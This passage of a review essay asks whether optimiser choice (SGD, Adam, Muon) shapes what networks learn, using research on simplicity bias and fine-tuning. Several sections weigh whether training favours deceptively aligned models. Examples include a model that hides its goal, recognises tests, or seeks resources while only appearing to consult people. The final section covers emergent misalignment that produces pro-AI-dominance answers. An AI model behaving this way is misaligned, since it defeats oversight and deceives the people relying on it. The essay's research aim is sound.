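The work on unlearning also doesn't support a simple rule that optimisers with more information about the loss are safer, or that cruder ones are. Shampoo approximates curvature, and models trained with Shampoo forgot less than those trained with Adam. Sophia also uses curvature, but it produced the least durable unlearning. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Sophia rescales each weight separately and so lacks the off-diagonal information to which Pascanu and colleagues attribute Shampoo's advantage.

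The language-model experiments measure refusals and knowledge in models with at most about eight billion weights. A deceptively aligned model could refuse every harmful request in these tests. A method that makes trained behaviour more durable might also preserve a hidden goal just as well as an intended one. None of these studies changes only the optimiser and compares how often the models deceive, so AISI's question remains open.

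## The view that architecture and data matter more than the optimiser

Some researchers doubt that a different optimiser would do much for safety, because they think the architecture or the data has more influence on the trained network. Some of them argue that a network's architecture favours simple functions even before training begins. Others argue that the training data largely determine what a network learns, so developers should work on the data.

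### Simple functions from random weights

Every setting of a network's weights produces a function, and many settings can produce the same one. Researchers call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. If one function takes up a much larger share of the possible weights than another, random weights are much more likely to produce it.

A single unit shows how lopsided the map can be. Consider a unit that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. It has 128 possible inputs, which can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ ways. If all labellings were equally likely, the chance of getting "always 0" would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. But the unit always outputs 0 if all seven weights are negative, and if random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, the chance of that is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. The unit is untrained, so this bias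 towards "always 0" can't come from an optimiser.

Larger networks can compute far more functions than this unit, but they have a similar preference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite theory and experiments in which the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) measures how hard the function's outputs are to compress, and a and b don't depend on the function. Each additional unit of complexity lowers this ceiling by the same factor.

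Suppose we draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that fit the training data. This removes the functions that don't fit but leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If f takes up a million times as much of weight space as g and both fit, f is still a million times as likely. SGD doesn't draw weights at random, so the architecture argument depends on whether it still ends up with the same functions.

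### How closely SGD matches random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images. That allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data perfectly.

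They trained a million networks from different starting weights and stopped each one after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. Hardly any random network labels 10,000 images correctly, so they approximated the random sampling by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The match was also good, though often looser, for Adam and three other optimisers, for networks that classified pictures of clothing, and for one that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function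 map is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser has only "second order" effects.

Those effects are not necessarily small in practice. With Adam, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve a reasonably good network. For the first question, the difference between 1.13% and 2.67% is minor, because a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data would get about half the test images wrong. But a developer choosing training settings only cares about improving a network that is already reasonably good.

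The match also broke down when they randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under SGD. They attribute this to the noisy labels, which make the fitting functions more equal in volume and so give the optimiser's own biases more influence over which function it finds. Text from the internet is full of errors and contradictions, so this exception may well apply to language models, although the comparison would take far too much compute to run on one.

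### A built-in Occam's razor

If a preference for simplicity explains why networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using ten-layer networks with 40 units per layer. They trained the networks on the correct labels for 64 of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs, then had them predict the other 64. They measured each function's complexity by applying a standard compression method to its list of 128 outputs.

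The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but the probability that random weights in an ordinary network produce any particular one falls roughly as 2^(−K). For example, there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20, but each is about 2⁸⁰ times less likely. The two factors cancel, so random weights don't overwhelmingly produce complex functions, even though these vastly outnumber simple ones. The peer-reviewed version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), claims that the cancellation is exact.

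With tanh units, drawing larger random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. When the standard deviation of the weights was 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. When the correct function was simple, networks that SGD trained from these larger weights made many more mistakes than those trained from the smaller weights. Both did badly when the correct function was very complex. Similar trends appeared on handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

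This is good evidence that a network's biases before training strongly affect what it learns. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because the experiment varied the size of the starting weights, not the architecture. The paper also states that SGD may add useful biases of its own.

### Training without gradients or without noise

Random sampling becomes possible on a real network when the training set is very small. "Guess and check" draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, this would take about 65,000 attempts for 16 examples and over four billion for 32. These experiments are therefore limited to a few dozen images and two classes.

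In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check to find random networks with the same loss as SGD-trained ones, after correcting for the size of the weights. The two groups had similar test errors. They concluded that architecture accounts for most of a network's ability to generalise and that SGD's bias is secondary. Their "volume hypothesis" is that solutions that generalise well take up much more of weight space than solutions that don't.

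Peleg and Hein (2024) reran the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the similarity to the starting weights. They used LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit those images perfectly.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
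| SGD from the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues drew every starting weight from between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and gradient are both nearly zero as soon as SGD classifies the images correctly. Training then stalls with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the images. When the starting weights are smaller, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the images. Weight size doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class has the higher output.

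In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found and that already classified every training image correctly. Further training still improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, so the optimiser clearly affected which perfect fit training reached.

They also varied the shape of the network and added a simple fully connected network and a small residual network to the comparison. Making networks wider improved SGD's results but had little effect on guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making networks deeper worsened the results of guess and check, and either worsened SGD's results or made no difference to them. They attribute this effect of depth to architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when they have enough data.

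Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained networks by gradient descent without batch noise. As Peleg and Hein summarise the result, gradient descent on the full dataset can perform about as well as SGD if the developer adds explicit regularisation. Noise therefore isn't essential, but the regularisation may supply the same bias that noise would have, as the explicit gradient penalty did for Smith and colleagues. The result also doesn't show how much gradient descent itself contributes.

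Peleg and Hein's experiment therefore removes much of the support that Chiang and colleagues gave the architecture view, at least for tiny training sets. It is harder to reconcile with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found. They stopped training at the first perfect fit, before SGD had much time to move the boundary, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the match persisted when they trained with the optimiser Adagrad for another 64 passes. The amount of data probably matters more. They used 10,000 images instead of 16, and the match became closer as they increased the number from 1,000 to 20,000. With enough clean data, the choice of optimiser may have little effect on predictions for ordinary test images.

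### Why random search sometimes works

Matrix factorisation is a case where gradient descent is provably better than guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check gets worse as the factors get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. The earlier two-by-two matrix, with known entries 1, 2 and 2, shows why. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum of many random terms. As the width grows, the entries behave more like independent random numbers, so the three known entries carry less and less information about the missing one. Guess and check ends up filling the gap with a random number centred on zero, whereas gradient descent from tiny weights gives approximately 4.

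Depth has the opposite effect. One direction tends to dominate a product of many random matrices, so the product is close to rank one even before training. Alexander and colleagues prove that, with suitable scaling, guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth. Their result on depth conflicts with that of Peleg and Hein, whose image experiments used far messier data and, as Alexander and colleagues suggest, may have had confounding factors.

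The most recent support for the architecture view is a proof about ReLU networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are a uniformly random choice among all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most of order

wdWD/n

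apart from logarithmic factors and constants. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The reason is that most of the spare weights can take many values without spoiling the small network's answers, so good solutions occupy much more volume than bad ones.

The proof means that, with enough data, a network can generalise without a clever optimiser. It is consistent with the result on matrix factorisation, because the bound also gets worse as W grows while n stays fixed. The proof applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training data.

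### What this means for deception

These experiments support Hubinger's reply to Belrose and Pope that a counting argument should count weights or programs, not functions. Random sampling counts weights, and it gives far better predictions than counting functions does. The experiments also support Belrose and Pope's broader point that training is nothing like a random draw from all the functions that fit the training data.

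The method of Mingard and colleagues doesn't give either side an estimate of how likely deception is. A deceptively aligned model and an aligned one give the same answers on ordinary test inputs, so the method would count them as the same function.

If the architecture view is right, that is not obviously reassuring. On this view, random weights already favour functions with short descriptions, which is close to the kind of simplicity in Hubinger's argument for deception. Any advantage this gives deceptive models would be much the same under SGD, Adam or Muon, so developers couldn't remove it by changing the optimiser.

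### Shaping the data instead

Developers can already influence what a model learns by changing its training data. *You Are What You Eat* argues that most alignment methods do this. Fine-tuning on chosen examples does it directly, while training on human preferences or a written set of principles changes the effective data less directly. The paper objects that developers control only the data and don't understand how the data, through the loss landscape and the model's internal structure, determines the model's behaviour on new inputs.

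*You Are What You Eat* argues that a good dataset may not be enough to produce the intended behaviour, even if that behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Under the free-energy trade-off, a simpler solution can be favoured when data is limited, even if it fits slightly worse. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that handles most training examples may be much simpler than the intended behaviour. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make this problem worse, because compression also gives up accuracy for simplicity.

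A model may also learn dangerous patterns from the data because those patterns are true and useful. Resources and influence help with almost any goal, and a model trained on enough of the world's text could learn to seek them for that reason. In another example from the paper, a very capable system learns that people make comparatively poor decisions. It might then stop giving their instructions real weight while still appearing to consult them.

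Empirical support for the simplicity part of this argument is thin. The paper cites experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised. This order fits the theory, but the simple solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity doesn't always work against the developers.

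*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a very simple solution probably relies on a superficial feature of the dataset, even if it passes tests on held-out examples. The paper proposes using a low-capacity network to detect whether a dataset contains such a shortcut. This corrects for simplicity bias without changing the optimiser.

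### Whether data make the bias less important

The data argument still relies on an inductive bias, namely a preference for simple solutions. Without it, there would be no reason to expect training to produce a crude rule instead of one that fits the data better. The argument implies that developers can leave this bias as it is and should instead choose data so that training penalises the unwanted solution more.

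For example, suppose a shortcut has a local learning coefficient 40 lower than the intended solution, and there are a million training examples. Its advantage in free energy is 40 × ln(1,000,000), or about 553. If the shortcut fails on one example in 10,000, and each failure adds 3 to the loss, the failures add 300 in total, so the shortcut still has the lower free energy. If developers include ten times as many examples where the shortcut fails, the failures add 3,000, and the intended solution has the lower free energy. The CoinRun agents are consistent with this, since moving the coin in a couple of per cent of episodes was enough to correct them.

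The calculation also shows that adding training examples does not help if two models answer all of them the same way, because the extra penalty stays at zero. A deceptively aligned model that never slips in training gives the same answers as an aligned one. More data can help only if they include situations where the deceptive model would act differently, and it may recognise those situations as tests. Data can therefore largely replace control over the bias for ordinary shortcuts, but the bias matters as much as before for a competent deceiver.

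Even for shortcuts, developers need to know how strong the bias is to judge how many awkward cases are enough. The formula is Bayesian, and real optimisers don't follow it exactly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, adds a further difficulty because, as *You Are What You Eat* points out, the model's behaviour determines which data it sees next. If the optimiser leads the model to learn some habits sooner than others, it could therefore change the later training data, and the effects of data and optimiser would no longer be separate.

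The paper also discusses the view that trial and error with data will be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. Its counterargument is the history of steam engines, which tinkerers built successfully until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports studying training in general rather than the optimiser in particular.

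### Average accuracy and rare behaviour

The evidence for the architecture view is mainly average test accuracy, but safety can depend on behaviour that hardly affects the average. Suppose two optimisers produce models that differ on one input in 10,000. Their accuracies can differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a random test set of 100 images has about a 1% chance of including such an input. A system that handles ten million requests a day would receive about a thousand such inputs a day.

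Mingard and colleagues found a case where two methods had similar average errors but often produced different functions. They compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The average errors were 1.88% and 1.69%, but about a third of the SGD runs ended in functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

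Agreement to within a factor of ten is also less impressive when the outcome is dangerous. If random sampling produced a deceptive model once in a thousand runs and SGD once in a hundred, the two rates would be close on a scale spanning thirty orders of magnitude, but a developer would regard them as very different risks.

Even if the optimiser adds little to average accuracy, it doesn't follow that it adds little to safety. The optimiser can matter most on inputs that the training data barely constrain, and a standard test set contains few of those. None of this shows that the optimiser does affect rare behaviour. Architecture and data may dominate there too, and a difference on a few test images could be harmless and due to chance.

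## Does changing only the optimiser change how a model generalises?

To test whether the optimiser changes a model's behaviour where the training data barely constrain it, researchers need tasks where at least two rules fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs.

A fair test keeps the data, the architecture and the starting weights the same and changes only the optimiser. Each optimiser also needs its own tuning, because a learning rate that suits SGD is often a hundred times too large for Adam. The models should be compared at the same training loss, not after the same number of training steps. Otherwise one optimiser may look better only because it trains faster.

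Tuning complicates the test because the learning rate is part of the implicit bias. Tuned comparisons use the best version of each optimiser, so the result depends on how the researchers define "best". Choosing settings by ordinary validation loss shows what a developer would get by default, while choosing them by accuracy on unusual inputs shows what each optimiser can achieve when the developer already knows which inputs will cause trouble.

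### A straight boundary and a bent one

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on points in a plane. In one setting, the first class forms one cluster, around (−0.375, 0), and the second class forms two, around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The best boundary bends around the first class's cluster, roughly along x₁ = −|x₂|/2.

They prove that gradient descent with very small steps learns the straight boundary x₁ = 0, which ignores the second coordinate. Sign descent, which is Adam without its moving averages, learns a bent boundary, which in a very wide network is x₁ = −|x₂|/3. For example, the point (−0.1, 0.5) is 0.57 from the first class and 0.38 from the nearest cluster of the second, and the straight boundary assigns it to the first class while the bent boundary assigns it to the second.

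This happens for the same reason that the two rules differed in the two-weight example. Consider a hidden unit that pushes the output towards the second class and whose weights initially point slightly upwards. It responds a little more to the upper cluster than to the lower one, so its gradient has a large horizontal part and a small vertical part. Gradient descent keeps these proportions, so the horizontal part gradually comes to dominate its weights. Sign descent moves equally far in both directions, so the unit ends up pointing diagonally towards the upper cluster. Units that initially point slightly downwards end up pointing towards the lower cluster, and the two groups of units together bend the boundary.

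The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. In experiments with limited data, a standard loss and ordinary Adam, the boundaries had the same shapes. But at comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than SGD's. Training on batches of 50 made Adam's boundary less bent, but it was still closer to the best boundary than SGD's was.

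The gap was much larger when the test inputs differed from the training data. Vasudeva and colleagues added a coloured patch to images of handwritten digits, red for 0 and green for 1 and 2, and trained networks to distinguish the 0s from the other two digits. They trained with each optimiser until the loss reached 0.005. On test images with the colours swapped, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% correctly and the one trained with Adam 86%. This result is compatible with the evidence for the architecture view, because that evidence came mainly from ordinary test images.

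Their experiment with strings of bits comes closer to a fair test. A rule involving eight bits determined the label, and one other bit agreed with the label in 90% of examples. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, used five random seeds, and compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both had reached. SGD scored 89.6%, about what a network would get by relying on the single bit, and Adam scored 97.9%. Making the starting weights a hundred times smaller raised SGD's score to 95.0% and Adam's to 98.1%, which closed most of the gap without changing the optimiser.

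### Worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks

Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained image and language models on four standard datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right answer. They averaged results over four runs. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of examples the model gets wrong most often, typically one where the misleading feature points to the wrong answer.

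| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 71.95% | 73.44% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 67.64% | 68.19% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.38% | 67.21% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.72% | 69.64% |

The differences on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences on the language datasets are large, but that comparison is not fair in the sense above. The researchers kept the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data and did not match their training losses. On the language datasets, they also tried two learning rates for Adam but only one for SGD. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was about 11 points lower than Adam's, so the SGD models may have learned the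 task less well. On MultiNLI, the averages differ by only 1.6 points, so it is more plausible that the models differ in how much they rely on negation words.

A model may also learn the right feature without using it. In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam, so both networks relied almost entirely on the digit. After the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.04% with SGD and 84.66% with Adam. This suggests that both networks already contained much of the information they needed, and that the Adam-trained network contained more of it.

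### Muon finishes weak patterns first

These results suggest that SGD's preference for simple solutions is a weakness. Dragutinović and colleagues found cases where it helps. They start from the deep linear network, where gradient descent learns strong patterns first. An idealised Muon, which they call spectral gradient descent, omits momentum and computes the singular value decomposition exactly. In the earlier notation, where the network has learned a pattern of strength s once ab = s, it gives every unfinished pattern the same speed:

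da/dt = db/dt = 1 while ab < s

If both numbers start at zero, then a = b = t and the learned strength is t². The network therefore finishes learning a pattern of strength s at time √s. With patterns of strength 4 and 1, by time 1 it has learned all of the weak pattern and a quarter of the strong one, and it finishes the strong one at time 2.

To test whether this carries over to a nonlinear network, they added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. Either the digit or the pixel alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with full Muon, SGD and Adam, choosing the best learning rate for each. Then they tested the trained networks on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

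The SGD network relied on the digit for longer than the Muon network did. Its accuracy stayed about the same with and without the pixel until accuracy without the pixel had peaked, while the Muon network's two accuracies diverged earlier. At the end of training, when the two features conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after training for ten times as long. A simple classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but relied on them to different degrees.

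The preference depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough. There was a similar switch when the pixel matched the label in only 95% or 90% of the training images, this time in tests where digit and pixel conflicted. Peak accuracy is a generous measure because a developer without such test images would not know when to stop training. The networks also had unequal losses at their peaks. The conflict tests at the end of training avoid the problem of choosing when to stop.

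### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Vasudeva and colleagues found that SGD's simplicity bias hurts generalisation, while Dragutinović and colleagues found that it can help. Both results make sense if SGD relies first on whichever feature gives the stronger signal. When the digit is the stronger feature and the shortcut is a dim pixel, the network mostly uses the digit. When the shortcut is a coloured patch that gives a stronger signal than the digit, the network uses the patch instead. Muon learns the two features at more equal rates, so it generalises better than SGD when the shortcut is strong and worse when it is weak.

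A pattern's strength differs from its simplicity in Hubinger's sense of a short description. "Check which pixel is bright" is a much shorter rule than a description of ten handwritten digits, but SGD still relied mainly on the digits while the pixel was dim. Experiments on strong and weak patterns therefore don't support the argument that gradient descent favours a deceptive goal because the goal is short to state. For them to support it, we would also have to show that the deceptive goal produces the stronger signal in training. The same applies to an argument that SGD favours the intended goal. Changing the brightness of one pixel was enough to change which optimiser was better, but neither paper gives a way to measure the strength of a goal such as honesty.

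### Perfect fits that fail on new combinations

A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, with no misleading feature, tests whether a network learns that several tasks are the same. There are seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must produce the same output vector for a number whichever domain it comes from. Each domain has its own input or output layer, but all share a hidden layer, a 64-by-64 matrix.

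The training data covers 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain. The hidden layer is large enough to memorise each combination separately, but it can also learn a single mapping that works for all of them. Networks trained with SGD and with spectral gradient descent both fit the 14 combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct outputs for the 35 combinations left out of training, while the spectral gradient descent network did badly on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is the number of independent directions the task needs, and the spectral gradient descent network's had a much higher effective rank.

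Gradient descent favours the shared mapping because every training combination that uses a part of the network adds to that part's gradient, so a part that serves many combinations grows faster than a part that serves one. Early growth is exponential, so the shared mapping fits the data before the separate mappings have grown much. Muon's update removes the differences in gradient size that make the shared mapping grow faster.

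In this experiment, the equal-loss condition clearly holds and the difference in behaviour is large. This is strong evidence that the optimiser can determine how a model generalises. It is much weaker evidence about any model in use, because the network is linear and the optimiser is an idealised version of Muon.

An experiment with a small transformer and the full version of Muon gave a similar result. The transformer learned to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip, so a skip of −2 gives 5, 3, 1, 7, 5. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen skip of −2 almost as well as the familiar skip of 2, but the models trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that the SGD model mostly used one attention head for all the skips, whereas the Muon model developed both heads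 at once and stored related skips separately.

SGD's advantage remained with more heads or a different held-out skip. It disappeared with cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), layer normalisation, or the fully connected layers that normal transformers have between attention layers. It also disappeared when each head had fewer dimensions. Since language models combine the first three features, the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to make them generalise better.

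Another test suggests that the order of learning is the cause. When AdamW updated the heads one after another, it did better on the unseen skip, although the result depended heavily on the learning rate. Presenting the skips to Muon in stages did not help. A developer might therefore get the benefit of SGD's learning order without using SGD by controlling when each weight is updated.

### Language models with the same loss

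Developers usually judge pretraining by the loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that two language models with almost the same loss can still differ in what they do afterwards, which leaves room for the optimiser to matter. They generated text from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. A transformer trained with AdamW to fill in missing words reached 3.204. A second one, trained with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206. A simple classifier identified a hidden grammatical category with 89.9% accuracy from the first model's activations and 83.1% from the second's.

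The extra objective produced the difference, so this is not a comparison of two optimisers. Another of their results is closer to an example of implicit bias. When they kept training a model with the same objective after its loss had stopped improving, its accuracy on later tasks continued to rise while the solution became flatter.

They explain this by the noise in language data. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so the gradients from individual batches don't vanish at the lowest loss, and SGD keeps moving among equally good solutions. With a batch size of B and a very small learning rate, they prove that it drifts according to

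dw/dt = −(1/4B) ∇Tr(H)

along the set of optimal solutions, where Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, adds up the curvature in all directions. The model with the spoiling objective had a trace of 19.34, compared with 8.01 for the normal one. The proof covers SGD and the experiments used AdamW, however, and the tests used text from the same source as the training data. Liu and colleagues also chose simplified data because reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would take too much computation.

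Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, come closer to an equal-loss test on realistic text. Their method changes the gradient before AdamW uses it. At each training step, it takes a series of small steps on different sources of data, such as code and mathematics, and passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. To see what this does, suppose there are two sources with gradients g₁ and g₂, and the method takes a small step of size γ on each. The second gradient comes from a point that the first step has already shifted. Averaged over both orders, and leaving out a rescaling of each step, the total movement is approximately

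−γ(g₁ + g₂) + (γ²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

The last term moves the weights towards places where the two gradients agree. If they agree throughout training, the sources' best solutions should lie close together. In a simplified model with K sources, the expected loss on a new source exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K, where a is the curvature and σ² measures how far apart the sources' best solutions are.

The experiments covered models with 130 million to 3 billion weights. The largest model reached nearly the same pretraining loss as it did with AdamW alone, but its loss on out-of-distribution text was 0.012 lower, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by up to 15%. This is the best evidence here that a change to the update rule can affect what a language model does while barely changing its pretraining loss. But the method also uses the source of each example, which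 plain AdamW ignores. Its theory also assumes that new tasks resemble the training sources, and a safety argument can't assume that about deployment.

### Adam and Muon after fine-tuning

Direct comparisons of Adam and Muon on language models are rarely made at equal loss, because Muon usually reaches a lower one. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared them on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Validation losses differed by 0.017, but the lower loss gave no advantage on seven standard tasks. Average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%, and most differences were within the noise. The model had only 130 million weights, and models that small do little better than chance on several of these tasks, so the result can't rule out a real effect.

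In a much larger study, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million weights and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times. They measured how well each model could learn a new dataset and how much it forgot of what it had learned in pretraining. Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining data, its models also did better after fine-tuning. With more pretraining data, AdamW's models learned the new task better for the same amount of forgetting.

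On a dataset of mathematics questions, AdamW gained the advantage at 320 pretraining tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights, and at only 10 for models with 600 million. Kimi K2 was pretrained on roughly 15 tokens per weight, which is above the threshold for the 600-million-weight models. But it is more than a thousand times larger than any model in the study, so the comparison is only a reason to run the test at a larger scale.

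Muon's models had the lower pretraining loss, which strengthens the result because AdamW's advantage after fine-tuning can't come from having fitted the pretraining text better. The researchers tuned both optimisers for the lowest pretraining loss, and the reversal remained when they instead chose the settings that worked best after fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues relate the reversal to the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Their "margin-to-spread ratio" is the correct token's score minus the average wrong score, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. If the correct score is 9 and the wrong ones average 1 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio should make it harder for small changes in the scores to push a wrong token to the top. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio with little data, and models trained with AdamW had it with a lot, which is consistent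 with the results after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent's ratio rises relative to Muon's as the data grow, approaching 3π/8 (about 1.18) times Muon's, but only for the first training step of a very simple memory model.

An optimiser's effect also depends on which optimiser trained the model before it. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* finds that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning disrupts what a model learned in pretraining, and that stronger updates do more damage. LoRA, which restricts the updates, narrows the gap between the two optimisers. A comparison of two fine-tuning runs can therefore be unfair even when they share the same data, architecture and starting weights, because one of the optimisers produced those weights. A developer who compared Adam and Muon for safety training on an Adam-pretrained model could mistake the damage from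 switching for a property of Muon.

### When the objective or the data cause the difference

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserves much more of a model's earlier knowledge, even when both methods reach similar performance on the new task. Both methods use gradients, so both are loosely "SGD", but the difference in how much knowledge they preserve doesn't come from the optimiser.

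They measure how far fine-tuning moves a model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a new distribution p and an old one q, it is

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. If the fine-tuning examples all use C, imitation pushes C towards 100%, and D approaches ln 10, or 2.30. A model that gives B 75% of the time and C 25% is also always correct, but its D is only 0.92, the smallest value possible without giving the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers stays closer to this second solution, because it mostly finds and rewards B, which the model already gave more often.

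Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning is biased towards solutions with a small divergence from the original model, and that the size of the divergence determines how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning can move a model arbitrarily far from the original, depending on the answers it imitates. The choice between B and C is a case of inductive bias, since both solve the task, but the bias comes from the source of the training answers.

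*Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as minimising the KL divergence from the ideal model in opposite directions. In a simplified setting with bell-shaped distributions, supervised fine-tuning can forget less if the original model's answers form a single cluster, while reinforcement learning forgets less if they form several. Language models are probably closer to the second case.

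Changing the objective and data can reduce forgetting in supervised fine-tuning too, without a different optimiser. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA caused such severe forgetting that a model with 14 billion weights performed worse after fine-tuning than one with 1.5 billion. Mixing in text that resembles the earlier training data and adding a penalty on KL divergence worked best, removing almost all of the forgetting while the model still learned the new task.

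A developer who changes several parts of training at once can easily mistake such effects for effects of the optimiser. If a company moves from supervised fine-tuning with AdamW to reinforcement learning with Muon and its model keeps more of its safety training, the company can't tell which change was responsible. Training with all four combinations of objective and optimiser would separate the two effects and show whether the optimiser's effect differs between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

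## Is the solution that training prefers the safe one? Evidence from emergent misalignment

Changing only the optimiser can change how a small network generalises, but this doesn't show which solution is safer. More direct evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which researchers fitted the same language model to the same harmful data in two ways, one much more dangerous than the other, and measured which one training prefers.

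### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding requests paired with code whose security holes were not mentioned in the answers. Afterwards the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that were misogynistic or favoured AI dominance. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original rates of harmful answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

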